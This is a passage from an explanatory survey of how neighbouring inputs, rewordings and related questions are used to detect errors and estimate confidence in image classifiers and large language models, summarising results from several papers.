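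On images, the learned score was hardly better than the trust score. For CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 0.837 for confidence, 0.870 for the trust score and 0.875 for the learned score. For small pictures of clothing, all three AUROCs were between 0.913 and 0.915.

### Looking up neighbours at every layer

Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, search for neighbours at each layer of a network instead of just one. Early layers respond to simple features such as edges and colours, and later ones to larger patterns, so an image can have different neighbours at different layers. The method works like this:

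1. Run the test image through the network and record the output of each layer.
2. At every layer, find the 75 training images with the most similar outputs.
3. For each possible label, count how many of these neighbours, across all the layers, have a different label.
4. Make the same count for several hundred held-out images, using their right labels. Find the share of them whose count is at least as high as the test image's.
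5. Choose the label for which this share is largest. The share is the prediction's credibility.

With four layers there are 300 neighbours. Suppose 12 of them have a label other than "cat", and 150 of 750 held-out images have 12 or more neighbours with the wrong label. The credibility of "cat" is then 150/750, or 0.2. This means that the training data supports "cat" less well than it supports the right label for most of the held-out images, not that "cat" has a 20% chance of being right.

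The method can replace the network's own label, but this barely changed accuracy on ordinary images. Accuracy rose from 90.6% to 90.9% on house numbers and fell from 99.2% to 99.1% on handwritten digits.

Papernot and McDaniel mainly tested credibility on unfamiliar inputs. When they gave the digit classifier pictures of letters, its average softmax confidence was 33% and its average credibility was 6%. For the house-number classifier on CIFAR-10 images, the averages were 52% and 15%. These averages don't show which score better separates familiar images from unfamiliar ones, because the two scales differ. On ordinary house numbers, softmax confidence was nearly always above 80%, while credibility was spread over the whole range.

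The early layers are most useful when someone has manipulated the image. The effect of a small manipulation grows from layer to layer, so the neighbours found in the early layers often still have the right label. Under one strong attack on a classifier of traffic signs, the lookup raised accuracy from 3.0% to 74.5%. Under another, it raised accuracy only from 6.5% to 13.6%, although most of the remaining wrong answers had low credibility.

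An attacker who knows about the lookup can target the first layer, making its output resemble that of a training image from another class. Papernot and McDaniel found that this fooled the method on 19.6% of digits and 70.0% of house numbers, though many of the altered pictures had also become ambiguous to people. Papernot and Frosst later wrote in *How to know when machine learning does not know* that the method doesn't make the underlying network robust. They claim only that it may help tell legitimate inputs from manipulated or unfamiliar ones.

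### An attempt to reproduce published checks

A tool called SelfChecker also works layer by layer. In each layer, it estimates how densely the training examples of each class lie around the input and picks the class with the highest density. It raises an alarm if the class picked in most of the selected layers differs from the predicted one. Pinconschi, Abreu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Neural Networks in Deployment*, tried to reproduce the published results for SelfChecker and for DeepInfer, which uses the network's weights to work out conditions that an input should meet.

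A replication of SelfChecker on CIFAR-10 matched the original results almost exactly. The network made 1,955 errors in 10,000 predictions. SelfChecker raised an alarm for 1,251 of the errors (64%) and for 239 of the correct predictions (3%). Among the predictions without an alarm, the error rate was 8.3%, compared with 19.6% overall.

SelfChecker did not run on tabular data until Pinconschi and colleagues changed how it estimates density. Even then, it raised an alarm for every prediction of one bank-marketing model and missed all 33 errors of one credit model. It also used the most memory of the tools they compared, about 40 gigabytes for CIFAR-10. Their results for DeepInfer matched the published ones on only two of four datasets.

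Pinconschi and colleagues left softmax confidence out of the comparison because earlier work had found it unreliable. Their study therefore doesn't show how many errors a simple confidence threshold would have caught at the same 3% false-alarm rate. Catching 64% of errors is useful, but it doesn't establish that the labelled neighbours were worth the extra memory and time.

### A kernel estimate of the chance of error

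Nearby labels can also give a direct estimate of how likely a prediction is to be wrong. Kotelevskii, Artemenkov and colleagues (2022), in *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network*, let each stored example vote for its own class, with a weight that falls as its distance from the input grows. The function that sets the weight is called a kernel. With a bell-shaped kernel, the weight might be exp(−d²/2):

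| Stored example | Distance d | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| cat | 1.0 | 0.607 |
| cat | 1.5 | 0.325 |
| dog | 2.0 | 0.135 |

The cats have 0.932 of a total weight of 1.067, or 87%, so the estimated chance that "cat" is wrong is 13%.

That estimate is unreliable if it rests on a few distant examples, so Kotelevskii and colleagues add a second term:

uncertainty = (1 − largest share) + 2√(2/π) τ.

Here τ is the typical error in the estimated share. It is inversely proportional to the square root of the density of examples around the input. If two inputs have the same shares but examples are 100 times sparser around one of them, that input's second term is ten times as large. The first term is high for ambiguous inputs, and the second is high for unfamiliar ones. Agreement among altered copies has no equivalent of the second term.

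The image tests measured how well the second term alone identified unfamiliar inputs. For a CIFAR-100 network shown house numbers, the term's AUROC was 0.897, compared with 0.797 for softmax confidence. On two collections of pictures chosen to differ from ImageNet, the term's AUROC was 0.995 and 0.824, compared with 0.804 and 0.282 for softmax confidence.

The gains were much smaller when Kotelevskii and colleagues tested error detection on three text classification tasks. The kernel estimate did about as well as softmax confidence on one task, and as well or better on another. On the third, a set of film reviews, it was clearly better only when they trained the model on a very small part of the data, and its advantage was slight from about 1.5% of the training set upwards.

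### When the nearest examples share the mistake

All these methods assume that inputs close together usually have the same correct label. When closeness is measured in a network's layers, this assumption is weakest for the inputs the network gets wrong. Training moves images that should get the same label closer together, and an image that the network mistakes for a cat usually ends up among the cats. Its stored neighbours are then actual cats, and their labels support the wrong answer.

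Kotelevskii and colleagues provide some indirect evidence of this. They found that the kernel vote gave the same label as the CIFAR-100 network for 97.5% of the images, which they present as reassurance that their estimate suits the network. But networks usually misclassify far more than 2.5% of CIFAR-100 images, and the one that Jiang and colleagues used misclassified nearly 30%. If Kotelevskii and colleagues' network had an even remotely similar error rate, the vote matched most of its mistakes. A narrow majority can still be a warning, and the rare disagreements did occur where the estimated uncertainty was high.

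In an example from Papernot and McDaniel, a well-known network labelled a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football as "basketball". The ten closest training images with that label showed basketball players, often with a ball of similar colour in the air. When Papernot and McDaniel cropped out the ball, the label changed to "racket", and the closest images with that label showed tennis players against green backgrounds. These comparisons suggest which features the photograph shared with the wrong class, but they don't prove that examples of the right class were further away, because they included only examples with the predicted label.

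### Neighbours according to a second model

One way around this problem is to check whether a different network finds the same neighbours. Deng and colleagues compared a classifier with CLIP, the general model trained on images and captions. The numbers inside the two networks have different meanings, so measuring distances from one network to the other is useless, but both networks can rank the same training images by similarity to the test image.

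The agreement score needs no labels and depends on where the classifier's nearest images come in CLIP's ranking. An image at position i adds 1/log₂(i + 1), and the score is the total divided by the highest possible total. If the classifier's three nearest images come 1st, 3rd and 6th in that ranking, the score is 0.87. If they come 50th, 200th and 1,000th, it is 0.19.

Deng and colleagues then use the score to adjust the temperature for each image, so that low agreement can reduce the confidence. They fit the size of the adjustment on held-out labelled images. The AUROCs for the convolutional network were:

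| Dataset | Softmax confidence | Ordinary temperature scaling | Temperature adjusted by agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.942 | 0.938 | 0.975 |
| STL-10 | 0.957 | 0.955 | 0.993 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.884 | 0.872 | 0.896 |
| Food | 0.888 | 0.886 | 0.923 |
| Birds | 0.860 | 0.859 | 0.883 |
| ImageNet | 0.862 | 0.864 | 0.864 |

These gains over softmax confidence, except the one on ImageNet, are some of the larger ones on ordinary photographs. The vision transformer's gains were only 0.002 to 0.016. The convolutional network's AUROC rose from 0.778 to 0.890 on corrupted CIFAR-10 images but did not improve on sketches of ImageNet objects.

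The second model has to be good at the task. Deng and colleagues tried many models in place of CLIP, and those whose neighbours were best at classifying CIFAR-10 images were also best at detecting errors, with a correlation of 0.91. But such a model could classify the images itself, which might prevent more errors than the check detects. Deng and colleagues also found that models trained on the same data tended to give similar agreement scores, even when their designs differed, so a second model trained on different data is more likely to add information.

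### Wrong labels among the stored examples

Stored labels can be wrong too. Papernot and McDaniel looked for test images where their method gave high credibility to a label other than the recorded one. Several of these images were clearly mislabelled, including a handwritten 4 recorded as a 9.

A single wrong label matters little among 75 neighbours at each layer, but it can determine the trust score, which depends on one example from each side. Discarding outliers helps if the mislabelled example is far from the rest of its supposed class, but not if people have mislabelled many similar examples in the same way, because these are close to one another. Jiang and colleagues also skipped this step on their larger image datasets to save time.

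Xiong and colleagues adapted their learned score to search for wrong labels. They flag a stored example if the classifier and the example's neighbours give its label little support. They applied this to 1.3 million questions from Quora that people had labelled sincere or insincere. One of the flagged questions was "What is the past tense of past tense?", which somebody had labelled insincere.

The researchers' method limits the share of correctly labelled examples that it flags, here to 5%. They estimated that about 3% of the labels were wrong. In every 1,000 questions, about 30 would therefore have wrong labels, while the method could flag up to about 48 that were labelled correctly. People would still need to read the flagged questions before changing any labels.

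## Neighbouring questions for language models

A large language model answers in free text instead of choosing a class from a fixed list. It writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, usually picking each token at random according to the probabilities it has just computed, so the same question can get different answers on different occasions. People can check an answer in three ways:

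| Check | Example | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the same question again | "Which major river flows through Vienna?", ten times | the Danube |
| Ask it in other words | "What is the name of the big river in Vienna?" | the Danube |
| Ask a related question | "Does the Danube flow into the Black Sea?" | yes |

Neighbour checks for a language model can use rewordings of a question or related questions, both of which are close to the original in meaning. A good rewording keeps the same right answer, so the model should answer it the same way. A related question has its own right answer, as an edited input in a contrast set often does, so the model's answers need not match.

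Self-consistency is the share of matching answers when a model is asked the same question repeatedly. It doesn't check neighbouring inputs, because the input never changes. For a given question and settings, the model has a fixed probability of giving each answer, and repetition estimates that probability. If "the Danube" has a probability of 0.8, 30 repetitions will produce it about 24 times. A million repetitions would estimate the 0.8 very precisely, but wouldn't show how the model answers when the question is reworded. Self-consistency is therefore a point-wise confidence, even though it takes many runs. It is useful when a company doesn't reveal its model's probabilities, or when many different texts express the same answer.

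### Right thirty times out of thirty

A model can give the same right answer every time and still switch easily to a wrong one. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, collected 995 questions that the model Qwen3-30B answered correctly in all 30 samples. They then asked each question after a made-up conversation in which other AI agents all gave the same plausible but wrong name. Accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%. In one case the model had always named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, but switched to Jacob Palis when the other agents named him.

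Xu and colleagues suspected that fragile answers come from facts the model has memorised in isolation. To test this, they built a set of 2,000 target questions, 500 each from science, arts and culture, social science and sport. Each target has 7.84 related questions on average. Some related questions ask whether the right answer has a certain attribute, some ask about a logical consequence, and others are multiple-choice and separate the right answer from similar ones. A language model wrote them, other models checked them, and at least two of three human experts had to approve each one.

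Their score, Neighbor-Consistency Belief (NCB), combines the share of right answers to the target question, f₀, with the shares for its m related questions:

NCB = f₀ × (f₁ × f₂ × … × f_m)^(1/m).

The second factor is a geometric mean. Suppose the model always answers the target correctly and gets three related questions right 100%, 80% and 50% of the time. The score is 1.0 × (1.0 × 0.8 × 0.5)^(1/3), or about 0.74. An ordinary average would be 0.77, so the geometric mean penalises the low value a little more. If the model never got the third question right, the score would drop to zero. In the terms used for classifiers, this is a form of neighbour accuracy, not agreement.

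Xu and colleagues justify the score with a Bayesian argument. If a model has memorised only the target fact and must guess at eight yes-or-no questions, it has a 1 in 256 chance of getting them all right. A model with well-connected knowledge would nearly always do so. Eight right answers would therefore multiply the odds of connected knowledge by about 256. This assumes the guesses are independent, which may be false, since a model that tends to answer "yes" could get several related questions right because of that tendency.

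### Which right answers survive pressure

The main tests again used only target questions that each model had answered correctly every time, so the questions did not differ in self-consistency. Xu and colleagues compared the 35% of questions with the highest NCB scores to the 35% with the lowest. The misleading material came from other agents in one test and from sources such as blogs, news reports and academic papers in the other. Some of it stated the wrong answer, while some gave only true facts about a similar person or thing. The table shows how far accuracy fell.

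| Model | Agents, low NCB | Agents, high NCB | Sources, low NCB | Sources, high NCB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 25.7% | 16.0% | 20.5% | 12.8% |
| Qwen3 | 28.8% | 17.6% | 24.3% | 14.6% |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 22.6% | 11.3% | 22.1% | 12.3% |
| OLMo2 | 28.3% | 18.7% | 19.3% | 11.8% |

Accuracy stayed higher for high-scoring facts in all eight comparisons, each with between 161 and 250 questions per group. The related questions therefore provided information that 30 identical answers did not. Token probabilities can differ even among answers that never change, so they might also have identified some of the fragile facts. These accuracies exclude refusals, and Qwen3-Thinking, which reasons at length before answering, refused low-scoring questions more often.

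The loss of accuracy depended heavily on the set-up. When every agent gave the wrong answer in the main tests, Qwen3's accuracy was about 62% on low-scoring facts and 81% on high-scoring ones, far above the 33.8% in the first experiment with the same model. Accuracy on both groups improved when a single agent gave the right answer. Telling a model to reason step by step sometimes increased the loss, for example from 25.7% to 31.6% on Qwen2.5's low-scoring facts. Asking it to reconsider its first answer usually reduced the loss, for example from 28.8% to 16.0% on Qwen3's low-scoring facts.

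This doesn't show that a low score indicates a wrong answer, because every target answer was right. NCB also couldn't be used to find wrong answers in its present form. Its first factor is how often the target answer is right, which is what an error detector is meant to determine, and calculating the other factors requires the right answers to the related questions.

Misleading context also differs from a slight blur or a reworded question because it is evidence, although false, and people often want a model to change an answer that a document contradicts. The tests measure which correct answers a model keeps when shown misleading context, but it could keep a wrong answer just as easily.

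### Training a model to hold its answer

Xu and colleagues also tried to make new facts less fragile. They took 100 facts that Qwen2.5 got wrong and trained it as follows:

1. Teach the model the facts from many paraphrased questions and answers.
2. Make two copies, a "teacher" that stays fixed and a "student" that keeps training.
3. Put a passage in front of each question, either about related facts or taken from ordinary web text.
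4. Train the student to give the same answer probabilities with the passage as the teacher gives without it.

The method uses the related questions to write some of the passages, but doesn't use the NCB score. Without pressure, the student was right 93.0% of the time, about the same as the 92.4% for the first step alone. Under the stress tests, its accuracy averaged 60.6%, compared with 30.9% for the first step alone and 33.4% for training on questions with supporting evidence.

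The gain is large, but the student trained for longer in total because it started from the finished first step. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of related passages from the effect of web text. Xu and colleagues warn that the same training could make a model keep a wrong answer when the context corrects it.

### Rewording as an error check

Rewording a question is meant to find wrong answers without an answer key. *SPUQ* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which GPT-3 was asked whether Jay-Z would reach 60 before Kendrick Lamar. It answered "No" with a probability of 92%, which was wrong because Jay-Z is older. Four rewordings produced two answers of "Yes" and two of "No", each with a probability of at least 83%. Half of them matched the original answer, so the new confidence in that answer was 50%.

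The full method can also add meaningless characters, change the general instructions to the model or make its choice of tokens more random. It gives more weight to rewordings that stay close to the original. Across five models and four sets of questions, it roughly halved the average gap between confidence and accuracy, partly because more random answers agree less often, which reduces overconfidence. Gao and colleagues report calibration and the correlation between confidence and accuracy, but not AUROC.

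Yang, Chen and Pitas (2024), in *Just rephrase it!*, did report AUROC, for three small models on multiple-choice science questions. They asked each question in about ten different wordings, took the most common answer and used its share as the confidence. These are the results on the harder of their two sets of school science questions:

| Model | Token probability | Rewording | Repeated sampling | Repeated sampling with rewording |
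|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.741 | 0.847 | 0.600 | 0.820–0.864 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.621 | 0.687 | 0.602 | 0.620–0.690 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.669 | 0.721 | 0.753 | 0.669–0.743 |

Rewording beat token probability on all three question sets. Adding rewording to repeated sampling helped the two 7B models on all three sets, but every kind of rewording tested made Llama-2-13B worse on all of them.

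These AUROCs are hard to compare because the methods scored different answers. With rewording, Mistral-7B's accuracy on these questions dropped from 74.2% to 60.2%. A method can raise its AUROC by adding mistakes that are easy to detect, as Jaeger and colleagues warned about retrained classifiers. A fairer test would keep the original answer and use the rewordings only to score it.

Yang and colleagues' theory of why rewording works gives little reason to expect it to do better than token probability. Suppose only two answers are plausible and the margin between them is m. Each rewording shifts the margin by a random amount, and the answer stays the same as long as the margin remains positive. If the shifts follow a standard logistic distribution, which resembles a bell curve, the share of rewordings that keep the answer is 1 / (1 + e^(−m)). This is also the answer's softmax probability.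 With a margin of 2, both are 0.88. Under these assumptions, rewording helps only when the provider hides that probability, because it estimates the same number.

### Comparisons from 2026

A larger test did keep the answers fixed. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, compared methods that don't need access to a model's probabilities, using four models, including GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, and 500 questions from each dataset. The rewording method, SPUQ, used the original question and four rewordings. The other two methods in the table compared five answers to the same question. SelfCheck measures how well these answers support the model's main answer, while semantic entropy groups them by meaning and measures how evenly they are spread over the groups. The AUROCs are averages over the four models.

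| Dataset | Rewording (SPUQ) | SelfCheck | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 0.803 | 0.782 | 0.768 |
| HotpotQA (questions combining several facts) | 0.796 | 0.803 | 0.782 |
| CoQA (questions within a conversation) | 0.728 | 0.763 | 0.733 |
| All three | 0.776 | 0.783 | 0.761 |

Rewording did best on general knowledge and worst on questions within a conversation, perhaps because these are harder to reword without changing what they refer to. Wang and Zhang call SPUQ "competitive but not leading" overall. A second rewording method averaged 0.756. A simpler method, which asks the model to list possible answers and give each a probability, averaged 0.771 in a single run, although it changed some of the answers being scored.

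In *Is This Your Final Answer?*, Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026) found that rewording the question worked slightly worse than repeating it on all six of their tests. They got better results by adding a neutral sentence before the unchanged question. Before asking which EP the singer Rosalía released in 2019, for example, they added "An artist might release an EP during any year of their career." They collected 30 answers with such sentences and 30 without, and scored how similar the two sets were. The AUROCs below are averages over 16 models.

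| Test | Self-consistency | Rewording | Neutral sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense | 0.643 | 0.634 | 0.722 |
| Arithmetic problems | 0.861 | 0.841 | 0.917 |
| School statistics | 0.577 | 0.547 | 0.597 |
| Long factual texts | 0.858 | 0.828 | 0.873 |
| Programming | 0.812 | 0.778 | 0.847 |
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 0.792 | 0.773 | 0.823 |

Wu and colleagues suggest that rewording did worse because the model that writes the new question sometimes changes its meaning. Adding a neutral sentence leaves the question's wording intact, so the right answer is more likely to stay the same. The gains over self-consistency are modest but appear in every test.

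Neither of these comparisons includes token probability, so they show which check to use when a provider hides the probabilities, but not whether neighbouring questions add anything when the probabilities are available. On ordinary images, agreement between neighbouring inputs added nothing when the probabilities were available.

### Answers that are consistently wrong

The school statistics questions were hard for every method because many of the wrong answers were stable. Wu and colleagues found a cluster of these questions that models consistently got wrong, with or without the added sentences, and they suspect that many models share the same misconceptions.

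In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much such errors matter. They called an error self-consistent if a model's most probable answer and 15 random samples all had the same wrong meaning. They tested detectors separately on these errors and on errors that varied between samples. The table gives the range of AUROCs across four models and two sets of questions.

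| Detector | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Trained detector reading the model's internal state | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| The same, with a second model's internal state added | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

Semantic entropy was excellent at detecting errors that varied across repeated answers but useless for self-consistent errors, where its detection score often fell below 0.5. This happened because a self-consistent error has the lowest possible entropy, while some right answers vary a little and have higher entropy. Token probability also detected self-consistent errors poorly, but in most cases slightly better than semantic entropy did.

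*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) found the same pattern among confident answers, defined as those with an average probability of at least 0.95. Self-consistency had an AUROC of 0.535 for one model and 0.516 for another, while the entropy of the models' token probabilities had AUROCs of 0.686 and 0.732. Kalita and Singh found similar results for confident image predictions.

Estimates of how many errors persist when a question is repeated vary widely. *The Alignment Paradox* reports that more than 68% of the errors on one test set persisted through ten repetitions. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that about 12% of one Llama model's made-up answers were identical all ten times. Requiring identical answers is stricter, which probably explains some of the difference. The second paper proposes training the model to give more varied answers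 when it is uncertain, so that repetition can reveal the uncertainty.

Larger models may not solve the problem. Tan and colleagues compared models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Errors that varied between repeated answers became much rarer as models grew, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. A larger model's errors are therefore more often ones that repeating the question won't reveal. However, Wu and colleagues found that their neutral-sentence score ranked answers better for larger models in the Llama and Mistral families, so checks that change the input may not follow the same trend.

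A second model can help detect errors because models don't always make the same mistakes. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. But the detector that used a second model needed labelled answers for training. In one test with a much larger second model, using only that model's internal state worked almost as well as using both models' (0.874 against 0.879), and anyone able to run the larger model could ask it the question instead.

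### Related questions without an answer key

Related questions might expose some stable errors that rewording misses. Feng, Htut and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Uncertainty*, observed that a model can confidently give a wrong answer to a question, yet give the right one while answering a different question that depends on the same fact. Their method uses this without knowing any right answers:

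1. Write several questions that require the fact, including rewordings of the original.
2. Give each question to a separate copy of the same model, and ask each copy for its answer to the original question too.
3. Let copies with different answers see each other's questions and answers, and keep or revise their own.
4. Count the final answers, giving less weight to copies that changed theirs often.

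After four rounds of discussion, a copy of the model that changed its answer twice gets three fifths the weight of one that never changed its answer. If the weighted answers are still too divided, the system declines to answer. Compared with methods that repeat the same question, this approach raised AUROC by 3.8% on PopQA, 7.5% on FreshQA and 5.2% on TruthfulQA, three sets of factual questions. The gain could come from the related questions, the discussion or both.

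The discussion is also risky because a model can drop a right answer when other agents agree on a wrong one, as Xu and colleagues showed. Feng and colleagues examined 50 questions that their model could not answer. The copies of the model settled on "I don't know" for 54% of them and failed to agree on 36%, and both outcomes are useful warnings. They all settled on a wrong answer for the remaining 10%.
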